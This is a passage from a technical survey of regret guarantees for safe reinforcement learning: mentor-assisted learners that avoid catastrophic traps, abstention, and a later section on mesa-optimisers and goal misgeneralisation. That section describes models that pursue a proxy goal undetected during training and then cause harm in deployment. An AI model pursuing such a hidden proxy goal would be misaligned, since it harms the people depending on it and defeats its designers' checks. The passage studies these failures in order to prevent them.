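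If the agent doesn't discount the future too weakly, two things happen with probability 1:

- The probability of asking goes to zero.
- Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

The proof relies on Mentee's initial uncertainty being finite, which means it can't keep expecting to learn a fixed amount from the mentor forever. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor would get. If its own policy earned less, Mentee would detect this and change the policy.

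Both guarantees concern the distant future, and neither comes with a rate. They also allow Mentee to enter a trap, because the mentor could do no better once Mentee is in it. Cohen and colleagues state that only the exploration is safe and that Mentee may still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs.

In the valve example with permanent loss, an agent of this kind that considered only the two codes would open the valve blind the first time it decided not to ask, because opening has a higher expected reward than leaving it closed. Kosoy's learner would delegate in the same situation, because it asks when its own action might be a trap.

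Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, while an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the mentor or any of three agents designed to become optimal in every environment. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee delegated about 7% of its steps to the mentor.

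The other agents had no mentor, so the experiment tests the value of knowing where the traps are more than it tests Mentee's rule for asking. The rule also had a drawback, because the mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser it had already found.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a mentor who can recognise danger should just block dangerous actions, since this interferes least with an otherwise successful agent. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger. In that case, the learner can safely follow the mentor but can't rely on the mentor to veto its dangerous plans.

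| Learner | Environment | What the mentor must do | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative inverse reinforcement learning | General; only the mentor sees rewards | Prefer better actions, more strongly as the horizon grows | Share of reward lost goes to zero |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Finitely many states, known from the history | Avoid all traps and sometimes act optimally | Regret of order n^(3/4) over a horizon of n steps |
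| Extension to latent catastrophes | Finitely many states, some of them dangerous | Avoid traps once the danger is over, and sometimes take the right step before that | Close to optimal if the danger develops slowly enough |
| Mentee | Any computable environment | Be safe to follow | Eventually at least as good as the mentor from the same position |

### When none of the hypotheses is exactly right

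All these theorems assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, and for most of them this includes the truth about the mentor. A small error about the mentor can make the learner far more dangerous, even when the mentor is more cautious than the learner assumes. Suppose the mentor at the valve opens a sound valve only 1% of the time, but both of the learner's hypotheses put this at 10%. If green means sound, the probability that the mentor leaves 44 valves in a row closed is then 64%, not 1%. The learner's overall chance of dropping the true code and wrecking the plant rises from 0.5% to 32%.

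A longer list of hypotheses makes this kind of error less likely, but the bound grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. Mentee's list of environments is as broad as anyone could reasonably want, but no computer could work through all of it.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) instead allows hypotheses to be incomplete. Each hypothesis gives every action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, rather than a single distribution. The environment may pick any distribution from the set at each step, even one chosen to hurt the learner. For example, a self-driving car could use precise probabilities for its own movements and leave open what unusual drivers might do.

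The model's value is the highest expected reward that an action can guarantee, whatever the environment picks. Regret is this value minus what the learner earns. If several models are true, the learner earns about as much as the highest of their guarantees.

For episodic problems with visible states, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order H × √(S³AK), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as K^(2/3). Their algorithm combines the models through a kind of prediction market, in which each model bets against the current forecast and gains wealth if the forecast strays too far from the set the model allows. Bets only redistribute wealth, so a true model can win only a limited amount, which limits the total error of the forecasts. Another bettor gains when the forecast overestimates the reward, which keeps the learner from being too optimistic. The algorithm is not computationally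 efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can achieve the square-root rate.

Incomplete models would help with the cautious mentor. A hypothesis could allow any opening rate between 1% and 100% for sound valves, and it would take about 460 closed valves, instead of 44, to make that hypothesis equally implausible. But Kosoy's delegation theorem requires exact probabilities, and Appel and Kosoy's bounds are for learners without a mentor. Their framework also needs at least one model that contains the truth. A model that allows everything meets this condition, but it usually guarantees no reward, so a learner can have low regret against it without earning any.

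The same thing happens with permanent loss. If we treat each episode at the valve as one round, a true model has to allow a reward of 0 after every action, because a wrecked plant yields 0. The guaranteed reward is then 0, so even a learner that opens the valve blindly in the first episode has no regret.

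## Does avoiding catastrophe lead to low regret?

The view under test is that low regret leads to safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start from safety instead. Their learner tries only to avoid catastrophe and can ask a mentor for help. They left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in a single run with irreversible actions. A 2025 paper by the same three authors and Juan Liévano-Karim shows that it can, under quite strong assumptions.

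### Multiplying the chances of survival

At each of T steps, the learner sees a situation described by n numbers. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who has a fixed policy, and takes the mentor's action. The payoff of an action is the chance that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of all T payoffs is the chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

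Sublinear regret is too weak a guarantee when mistakes can be catastrophic. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner's risk per step is 1/√T. The average risk goes to zero as T grows, but over 100 million steps the risk is 1 in 10,000 per step, and the learner would cause 10,000 catastrophes on average if it could survive them. To have a 99% chance of surviving the run, it must keep its average risk per step near 1 in 10 billion. Plaut and colleagues therefore require *subconstant regret*, meaning that total regret goes to zero as T grows. They also require the number of questions to be sublinear, since the learner could otherwise match the mentor by always asking.

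Regret can be subconstant even though a learner can't take back a risk it has already run, because this guarantee, like Kosoy's, compares different learners for different T, and a learner that has to run for longer is more careful at every step. Plaut and colleagues remark in the 2025 paper that restarting the algorithm with a doubled horizon each time removes the need to know T. This doesn't seem to work for subconstant regret, for the same reason as with Kosoy's learner.

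The learner never observes the payoffs. People can usually see whether an accident happened, but not how likely it was. Everything the learner knows about danger therefore comes from the mentor's answers.

### Why a safe mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, for any learner that asks a sublinear number of questions, worst-case regret goes to 1 as T grows. Even with a mentor that never causes a catastrophe, the learner either keeps asking or almost certainly causes one.

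In the proof, each situation is a random point between 0 and 1. The proof divides this range into equal sections and randomly chooses which of two actions is safe in each section. The other action is slightly risky, and the risk is highest in the middle of the section. The mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other.

If T is 100 million and a learner asks 10,000 questions over a million sections, at least 99% of the sections never get a question. The learner can only guess there and is wrong about half the time. If the risk of the wrong action rises by 1 per unit of distance from the nearest edge of a section, it never exceeds one in two million and averages one in four million. But the risks from about 50 million wrong guesses add up to about 12.4, so the learner's chance of surviving is e^(−12.4), or about four in a million.

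This works only with the right number of sections. With too few, the learner could ask about all of them. With as many sections as steps, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that a learner that never asked would still have about an 88% chance of surviving. For any sublinear number of questions, some number of sections between these extremes makes a catastrophe almost certain as T grows.

### Local generalisation

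The learner needs some way to use an answer in a situation it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which roughly means that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x and μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a there. For some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

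The left side is the extra risk of being in x and doing what the mentor would do in x′.

Suppose the valve has a pressure gauge with readings from 0 to 1. The mentor opens the valve at readings below 0.6 and leaves it closed otherwise. Opening it above 0.6 bursts it with probability equal to the reading minus 0.6, so the risk at 0.65 is 5%. This satisfies the condition with L = 1. If the learner has seen the mentor open the valve at 0.59 and does the same at 0.61, the risk is 1%, and the condition allows up to 2%.

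The numbers that describe a situation don't have to be physical measurements. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which usually indicate similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description would have to treat the two spots as very different. The learner doesn't need to know L or the description, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

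Without local generalisation, a single wrong action could be fatal no matter how similar the situation was to a familiar one. The learner would have to make no mistakes, which the 2024 paper proves is impossible in general, even for the fairly simple mentors described below.

### What the learner must know about the mentor

The example with a million sections satisfies local generalisation, so a further assumption is necessary. The assumption is that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Two standard measures of simplicity apply when there are two actions.

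The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of situations for which its policies can produce every possible combination of actions. For example, one class contains all policies that open the valve below some pressure limit. At a single reading, some of these policies open the valve and others don't. At two different readings, no policy in the class opens the valve at the higher one and leaves it closed at the lower one, so the VC dimension is 1. With a million independent sections, the VC dimension is a million. The negative result depends on the VC dimension growing with T.

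The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an opponent who picks the situations can force even the best learner to make. It is infinite for pressure limits, because the opponent can keep choosing a reading halfway between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest known to be unsafe, and make the learner's guess wrong every time.

The guarantees require either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and *σ-smooth* situations. Smoothness means that the probability of any set of situations is never more than 1/σ times its probability under some fixed distribution, so an opponent can't keep aiming at a smaller and smaller range of readings. If the learner saw the mentor's action after every step, its total number of mistakes would be at most d for Littlestone dimension d, and of order d × ln T + 1/σ for VC dimension d. With more than two actions, the learner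 can run a separate predictor for each action.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

The algorithm follows a default learner in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. In the 2025 version for smooth situations, it starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class and gives each an equal weight. At every step it does the following:

1. Propose an action at random, with a probability equal to the total weight of the policies that would take it.
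2. Look through the stored situations in which the mentor chose this same action. If none is within a distance ε, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and store the answer.
3. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
4. With a small fixed probability, also ask the mentor for the purpose of learning, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

Restricting step 2 to answers with the same action matters for safety. The learner may have seen the mentor leave the valve closed many times at a reading of 0.65, but those answers don't make a proposal to open it at that reading familiar. The mentor never opens the valve above 0.6, so the learner asks the mentor.

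The learner can still make mistakes close to the limit. Suppose ε is 0.0001 and the mentor once opened the valve at 0.59995. At 0.60002 the learner may open it without asking, because the two values differ by only 0.00007, which is less than ε. The risk is then 0.00002. In general, a mistake in a familiar situation adds at most L × ε to the risk.

### From random questions to subconstant regret

The 2025 paper proves its main theorem through three successive reductions, each turning a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

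The first reduction takes a learner designed to see the mentor's action after every step and shows it the action on only k of the T steps, chosen at random. The learner learns nothing on the other steps, so the bound on its mistakes grows by a factor of about T/k. If it asks the mentor a million questions over 100 million steps, it may hold a mistaken belief for about 100 steps before asking a question that reveals the mistake.

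The *second reduction* adds the familiarity check. Define *catastrophe regret* as the sum over all steps of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. If the mentor is perfectly safe, this sum is an upper bound on the learner's chance of ever causing a catastrophe. If M is the expected number of steps on which the default learner proposes the wrong action, catastrophe regret is at most

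L × ε × M.

The check also requires extra questions. On average, at most M of them arise because the default learner proposed a wrong action. The rest arise in situations where it proposed the right one. Any two of these situations with the same action must be more than ε apart, because otherwise the earlier answer would have made the later situation familiar. Only about 1/εⁿ such situations fit into a bounded n-dimensional space.

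A smaller ε therefore makes mistakes less dangerous but requires more questions. The 2025 paper sets ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For the pressure gauge, n = 1, so at T = 100 million, ε is 0.0001 and k is a million. M is about 100, so catastrophe regret is about 0.01, or 1%, and it shrinks as T^(−1/4). These figures leave out a factor of order L × (d × ln T + 1/σ), about 20 here, so the guarantee is closer to 20%.

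The 2024 version has slightly different rates. With n = 1 and the same T, its regret bound is about 0.002 before such factors, but the learner asks on about 4.6% of steps instead of 1%.

### How avoiding catastrophe limits lost reward

The *third reduction* adds ordinary reward. The learner now acts in a single run without resets, sees the state, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its actions determine later states, and traps are possible. Plaut and colleagues compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to "Heaven" and the learner to "Hell", the learner's regret is T − 1.

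The algorithm stays the same. If its catastrophe regret is at most R for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, the theorem says that its reward regret is at most

(T + 1) × R.

The proof compares the two runs through an imaginary middle case, in which the mentor's actions are scored in the states the learner has reached. Write s for the learner's state at some step, a for its action, and s* for the mentor's state at the same step of its own run. The difference in their rewards is then

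[r(s*, m(s*)) − r(s, m(s))] + [r(s, m(s)) − r(s, a)].

The first bracket is the loss from being in a worse state, and the second is the loss from taking a worse action there.

The worse actions are easy to deal with if the reward satisfies local generalisation. The assumed guarantee covers every payoff function that does, so we can use the reward as the payoff function, even though it has nothing to do with catastrophe. The second bracket then adds up to at most R over the run.

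The proof for worse states uses the same idea in a less obvious way:

1. For each step, consider every set of states and compare the mentor's chance of being in it with the learner's. Let D be the largest amount by which the mentor's chance is higher. At the first step D is zero, because both start from the same distribution.
2. If the learner took the mentor's action at some step, D could not grow at that step, since the same rule would move both runs forward. D can grow only because the learner's own action makes it less likely to reach some set of states than the mentor's action would.
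3. Choose, for each step, the set for which this reduction is largest. Call it a "catastrophe" if the next state is outside that set.
4. The chance of reaching the chosen set is now a valid payoff function. The guarantee says that the reductions over the whole run add up to at most R, so D never exceeds R.
5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in worse states loses at most D per step on average, and at most T × R in total.

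Adding the worse actions gives (T + 1) × R. The factor T is hard to avoid, because in the "Heaven or Hell" problem a learner that goes wrong with probability p has a catastrophe regret of p and a reward regret of p(T − 1). Sublinear catastrophe regret would therefore not be enough to ensure sublinear reward regret, since even a constant R would allow reward regret to grow linearly.

### What the theorem means by avoiding catastrophe

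Staying safe in a particular environment doesn't guarantee high reward. In the valve example with permanent loss, a learner that never opens the valve never bursts it, but its regret is still K/2.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because that learner doesn't satisfy its premise, which requires low catastrophe regret under every payoff function in the model, including one that counts a missed reward as the catastrophe. If the mentor opens sound valves, a learner that keeps them closed has high regret under that function. The learner isn't told which outcomes are catastrophic and never sees the payoffs, so it can only protect itself by doing what the mentor does wherever the difference could matter. The theorem is therefore a partial converse at best. High reward follows from matching the mentor in every respect the model allows, not just in avoiding actual catastrophes.

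The proof also needs local generalisation for the transitions between states, which means that doing what the mentor would do in a nearby state must lead to nearly the same distribution over next states. This is much more demanding than the version for catastrophes. For example, a mentor might steer a car to the left of an obstacle when the obstacle is slightly right of centre, and to the right when it is slightly left of centre. Near the centre, both choices may be equally safe, but they take the car to different places, so the condition fails unless the description of the situation places the two cases far apart. Copying the wrong choice might lose no reward, but the proof treats any difference between the two runs' states as a possible loss.

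The pressure gauge satisfies the condition if each new reading is independent of the learner's action and a burst permanently wrecks the plant. Copying the action the mentor took at a nearby reading then changes only the small probability of a burst.

The benchmark for regret is the mentor's reward, which may be well below the best possible. If the mentor always leaves the valve closed, a learner that copies it earns nothing but has zero regret. Kosoy's learner can outperform a cautious mentor, but Plaut and colleagues' learner doesn't use rewards, so it can't discover that the mentor could do better. It also inherits the mentor's risks. The 2024 paper suggests that if a high-stakes application has no nearly safe mentor, it may be better not to build the application.

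### The final rates

For n-dimensional states, both the reward regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants, logarithms and other factors. The following table gives values for T = 100 million steps. The third column is both the number of questions as a share of all steps and the regret as a share of its maximum.

| Dimensions, n | Distance ε that counts as familiar | Share at T = 100 million | Steps needed to bring the share to 1% |
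|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1% | 100 million |
| 2 | 0.002 | 4.6% | 10¹² |
| 4 | 0.025 | 16% | 10²⁰ |
| 9 | 0.16 | 40% | 10⁴⁰ |

Describing a car's surroundings would take far more than nine numbers. Plaut and colleagues say that the rates are barely sublinear when n is large. Their learner starts with no data and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it has to ask questions across the whole space. They suggest that an initial set of examples could improve the rates considerably.

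Traps don't seem to cause the slow rates. A 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinitely many states, has the same exponent even though every mistake is recoverable. The two earlier results with help and irreversible actions assumed finitely many states. Maillard and co-authors' 2019 result lets the learner request trial runs from its current state, but in the worst case both the regret and the number of trial runs are linear. Kosoy's bound also requires a finite list of hypotheses. The 2025 theorem appears to be the first of its kind for an infinite state space with traps.

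Almost all of the regret in the bound comes from ending up in worse states. With one dimension and 100 million steps, the learner makes about 100 wrong choices, which directly lose at most 100 in reward. The possible loss from the worse states that follow is about a million. The final theorem bounds the direct loss by the number of wrong choices, so the reward doesn't have to satisfy local generalisation.

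The algorithm also takes a lot of computation. Its list of policies can have up to (41T)^d entries. For 100 million steps, that limit is about 4 billion when d = 1 and 17 billion billion when d = 2.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The guarantee requires the learner to measure distances perfectly. If it mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, the limit of L × ε no longer applies, and a single mistake may be fatal. Plaut and colleagues compare this assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

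In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports discouraging tests of such detectors in CoinRun, a simple video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of a level during training but could be anywhere in the tests. A good detector should have detected the change and handed control to an expert. Two established methods, one based on disagreement between several networks, did no better than asking for help at random. Asking for help when the learner gave no action a high probability worked better, but the best results were still moderate.

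The other successful rule was to ask for help with a fixed probability at every step, so the expert eventually took over levels the learner failed to finish. This worked only because the learner's mistakes in CoinRun do no harm while it waits, whereas in an environment with catastrophes the request might come too late.

### Which steps a hidden state would break

Plaut and colleagues also assume that the learner sees the full state, and they leave partial observability to later work. A hidden state would affect several steps of the proof.

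The familiarity check would fail first. Local generalisation doesn't hold for what the learner can see, because two identical observations may require different actions. In the earlier valve example, suppose one in 1,000 valves with a green light is cracked. The mentor can hear the crack and leaves that valve closed, but the learner sees only the light. Once the learner has seen the mentor open a valve at a green light, every green light is at distance zero from a stored answer. The learner then opens these valves without asking, and bursts about one in 1,000 of them for as long as it runs.

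The limit on the number of mistakes would fail too. It requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of rules for choosing an action from the learner's own inputs. If the mentor has information that the learner lacks, no such rule predicts the mentor's answers, and asking more questions doesn't fix this.

If the mentor bases its actions only on what the learner can see, the first two reductions may still hold. The 2024 paper lets the payoff function change from step to step in response to earlier events, so that change could include the effect of a hidden state. Local generalisation would then have to hold whatever the hidden state was.

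The third reduction would still fail. In its second step, D can't grow while the learner takes the mentor's action, because the next state depends only on the present state and the action. But the next observation can depend on more than the present observation and the action. For example, the learner and the mentor may see the same green light after different histories, even though the valve is sound in one case and cracked in the other. The same action then leads to different results.

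One repair is to treat the whole history of observations and actions as the state. The next observation then depends only on this history and the next action, as the proof requires. But every step adds at least one dimension to the state, so in a run without resets the number of dimensions grows without limit. Even with ten dimensions and 100 million steps, the learner asks on about 43% of steps.

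Using the belief as the state keeps the number of dimensions fixed, at one less than the number of hidden states. The chance of a catastrophe is an average over hidden states, so it changes gradually with the belief, which suits local generalisation. However, computing the belief requires the transition and observation probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. If its model is wrong, the learner may assign similar beliefs to a dangerous situation and a safe one, without any sign of the error.

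### Acting without a mentor

The approach fails if no mentor is available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step, the learner sees an input and either *commits*, by following a policy it learned earlier, or *abstains* for a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining gives no information about what would have happened if the learner had committed.

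The earlier policy works well at one known point, which represents the conditions it was trained in. Its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, so the learner can commit near the known point without risking a very large loss, and use what it observes there.

Liaw and Plaut prove that this caution is necessary. Suppose the distance from the known point is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The average distance is infinite. If the reward falls steadily with distance, a learner that always commits at the first step has infinite expected regret from that step alone. Standard bandit algorithms commit at the first step because they begin by trying every action.

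Their algorithm divides the space into small cells and never commits outside a radius that grows with T. Inside that radius, it commits unless its observations show that the cell is harmful. If inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, regret is sublinear, though the bound again gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if the distribution may change with T so that every input is at distance T, because the learner then has no safe place to start.

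This guarantee is weaker than the ones with a mentor. The bound is sublinear but not subconstant, so total harm may keep growing with T. It suits losses that add up, such as damage to equipment, better than it suits a single event that ends the run.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) keeps the mentor and returns to very general environments, like those of Cohen and colleagues. Its agent normally follows the policy that would be best if it never had to hand over control. The first time an event occurs that a simple rule describes as catastrophic, the agent immediately yields to a mentor, who can shut it down. The guarantee requires mentors that never cause such an event, even when they take over in a state the agent created. The agent is also not computable, and a mentor may be unable to stop a successor the agent already built.

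A learner might also get evidence from close calls, such as two cars missing each other by a few centimetres. Plaut lists learning from close calls as an open problem. They reveal danger without causing damage, so a learner could use them when it has no mentor. But a near miss and a crash are very similar situations with completely different outcomes, which is difficult to represent with assumptions like local generalisation.

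## Does a regret bound cover a learner whose goal differs from the reward?

The dispute that led to Clifton's claim began with Hubinger's worry that training can produce a *mesa-optimiser*, his term for a model with a goal of its own. Suppose a model trains in mazes where a green arrow always marks the end. The model may learn to pursue the arrow instead of the end of the maze, and nobody will notice as long as the two are in the same place.

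### Exploration that serves a goal and exploration that tests it

Hubinger argued that such a model explores only to serve the goal it already has. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, it would look for efficient routes to the arrow, but it would have no reason to visit both the arrow and the end of the maze to find out which one its designers meant. He called the search for routes *capability exploration* and the search for the intended goal *objective exploration*. Capability exploration alone can make matters worse, because the model gets better at reaching the wrong place.

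Shah replied that a model's goal has no effect on across-episode exploration, because the designers' algorithm does that exploring. Hubinger still expected some across-episode exploration to arise naturally, since a model with a fixed goal would benefit from changes that help it pursue that goal. Shah disagreed, at least for episodic training, because deep reinforcement learning optimises reward within each episode. Clifton's claim applies best to an algorithm that plans across episodes. Shah allowed that such an algorithm would explore across episodes, but thought it would be a strange thing to build.

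In his follow-up post, Hubinger no longer expected this, with a tentative exception for a model that knows it is in training.

On objective exploration, Shah answered that a model should value information about its goal as it would any other information. This requires a probability for each goal the designers might have, and if those probabilities are right, maximising expected reward leads to the right amount of exploration. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that nobody knew how to choose the probabilities, train a model to use them, or check that it did.

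They also disagreed about the term "safe exploration". Shah had reported that machine learning researchers use it to mean avoiding accidental mistakes. Hubinger objected that it isn't clear what counts as an accident from the model's point of view. If an accident is a failure the model didn't intend, then avoiding accidents only makes the model better at pursuing its own goal, whatever that is. If it is any failure that earns a low reward, the term covers every failure to generalise. He therefore preferred his own definition, based on across-episode exploration.

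Shah answered that the engineer, not the model, decides what counts as an accident. This works for current systems, such as a self-driving car that has to learn without any collisions. He asked for a case that fitted one definition but not the other, and Hubinger said he couldn't give one because he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a clear meaning. The disagreement seems to be mostly about words, since Hubinger also judged exploration by the designers' reward, not the model's goal.

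Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, OpenAI's test environments for safe exploration, questioned the use of episodes. People learn without episode boundaries, so he expected, with low confidence, that AI systems would eventually do the same and that the two kinds of exploration would then merge. He also expected no sharp line between accidents and acceptable behaviour, because a robot arm, for example, should avoid needless wear as well as crashes.

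Hubinger agreed that the two kinds of exploration could merge, but he remained worried, because a model that explored throughout one long run would still do so to serve its current goal.

### What a regret theorem covers

The regret formula contains only the reward that the designers specified and the policies that the learner used, not the learner's goal. If a bound holds for K episodes, the learner's regret over those episodes stays within the bound, whatever the learner's goal is.

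But each theorem applies to a particular algorithm. Optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, for example, always follows the policy with the highest expected reward under any plausible model, so it has no other goal. None of the theorems discussed so far covers a neural network that acquired its goal during training. A bound also covers only the episodes over which regret is summed, so it doesn't limit what a policy does after learning stops or in a different environment.

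Suppose every valve in the valve example also has a gauge that always shows its true condition. In the training plant, a green light always means the valve is sound. The goals "open sound valves" and "open valves with a green light" therefore lead to the same action in every episode. The designers then stop training and move the model to a second plant, where the gauges still work but an electrician has wired the lights the other way round.

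| Goal of the model | Regret per episode in the training plant | Regret per episode in the second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Open sound valves | 0 | 0 |
| Open valves with a green light | 0 | 500.5 |

A model that pursues green lights has zero regret in training, even over a billion episodes. In the second plant it bursts about 500 valves in 1,000 episodes. It may be able to read the gauge correctly, but its goal doesn't depend on the gauge.

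More exploration in the training plant wouldn't have helped, because the light and the gauge always matched there. A larger C wouldn't have helped either, because it makes each burst in the second plant worse but leaves regret in training at zero.

If training continued in the second plant, a burst would provide the missing evidence. The first burst would come after two episodes on average, and the model's expected regret would be 1,001 by then. A bound that covered both plants could therefore be quite low, but it would still allow at least one catastrophe.

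### Goal misgeneralisation and minimax regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formally study *goal misgeneralisation* in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A policy misgeneralises its goal when it remains capable in new situations but pursues a *proxy* there, a wrong goal that led to similar behaviour during training.

A *level* is one version of the environment, such as a maze with the cheese in a particular place. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than d short of the best possible reward for the true goal. In the remaining levels, any policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Total reward lies between 0 and 1.

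If α is at most ε, the theorem shows that some policy

- comes within ε of the best possible reward in training, and
- pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where it falls more than βd short of the best possible reward.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. In training, this policy loses at most 1 on a fraction α of the levels and nothing on the rest. In deployment, it loses more than d on a fraction β of the levels. When α and ε are both zero, this is the case of the two plants. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training is likely to find it.

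Now suppose the designers reverse the lights in 1% of training episodes. A model that pursues green lights then loses about 5 per episode on average, ten times as much as one that never opens a valve. Here a large C does help, because it increases the average loss from even rare disagreements between the goals. But 5 is only 0.5% of the reward range of 1,001, so a training method accurate to within 1% of that range could still produce the model that pursues green lights.

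Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose a different training objective, *minimax expected regret*. For each policy, an adversary chooses the mixture of levels that gives that policy its highest expected regret. The goal of training is to find the policy for which this highest expected regret is lowest. Against a model that pursues green lights, the adversary would reverse the lights in every episode.

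They prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible reward for the true goal, under any mixture of the same levels. If the policy can observe which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every mixture, including the one in deployment. The converse also holds, so only these policies are this robust to every possible change in the mixture.

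The designers must be able to train on distinguishing levels, and the reward must be correct there, but they don't have to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing. Because the adversary looks for the worst failures, the method suits a simulator, where a failure such as a burst valve hurts nobody. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as asking an expert for help when a situation is unfamiliar.

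### When the policy cannot see the level

The guarantee gets weaker under partial observability, because one policy may have to act in several levels that look the same but require different actions. Some regret is then unavoidable. The policy's reward in deployment may fall short of the best achievable by up to ε + g, where

g = lowest achievable worst-case regret − lowest achievable regret in deployment.

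Suppose the levels are the two codes from the original valve example, and the policy has no gauge and cannot inspect the valve. A wrong guess about the code has a regret of 500.5, while leaving the valve closed has a regret of 0.5 under both codes. The minimax policy therefore never opens the valve, which is safe but earns nothing. If green always means sound in deployment, a policy that followed the light would have zero regret there, so g is 0.5, the amount the minimax policy loses by keeping the valve closed.

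Abdel Sadek et al. suggest that a refinement like that of Beukman et al. (2024) could address this weakness. It would add criteria for choosing among policies with the same worst-case regret, but it wouldn't change the result in this example because only one policy achieves the lowest worst-case regret.

### Experiments with mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. In one, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner during training, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish, so the proxy is "go to the dish". In the most complex maze, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Chests outnumber keys in most training levels but not in the tests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it can use.

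They compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two methods that favour levels where the policy's estimated regret is high. One method stores and replays such levels, and the other also edits them to create similar ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution from zero to 10%, and added a baseline in which every level was distinguishing.

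With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until the share reached about 10%. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced the right behaviour at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. When the editing method was given the exact maximum reward achievable in each level, it worked in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

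That information is rarely available in practice. The more realistic version estimates regret by subtracting the policy's current reward from the highest reward it has achieved in that level. In the key maze, the editing method did worse than ordinary training with this estimate. The distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the mouse seldom earns a high reward by chance, and the regret estimate is too low. Such an underestimate is especially worrying when the mistake is a catastrophe, because the method may never select the levels that would expose it.

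When training contained no distinguishing levels, replaying old levels could not produce any. The editing method could still succeed, but only if its edits could create them.

### Learning a goal that only a human knows

Hubinger proposed a model that is uncertain about its goal, and Shah compared this proposal to *assistance games*, in which a human and an AI assistant share a reward but only the human knows what it depends on. The setting of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where only the mentor knows the reward function, is a special case of an assistance game.

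Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove regret bounds for an assistance game with T rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts. The assistant sees this action but not the preference, and then acts. Both then see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on both actions and the preference.

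Regret compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant. However, the guarantee counts only a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward:

regret = 0.63 × (best pair's total reward) − (total reward earned).

With M human actions and N assistant actions, this regret is at most of order

M^(5/4) × N^(3/4) × T^(3/4) × log(NT),

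plus a smaller term of order MN√T. With two actions each, and ignoring the constant, the bound is lower than the largest possible regret only after about 300 million rounds.

The factor of 63% is a serious problem when catastrophes are possible. Suppose the human can see whether the valve is sound and the assistant decides whether to open it. With rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the best pair averages about 0.9995, and 63% of that is about 0.632. That is about −368 per round in the original units, so the guarantee allows a burst in roughly 37% of rounds for as long as the run lasts.

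A faster learning rate would not fix this. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can have sublinear regret with a larger fraction, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is a worst-case result, but the valve problem is small enough to solve exactly by trying every pair of policies.

### Where the rates come from

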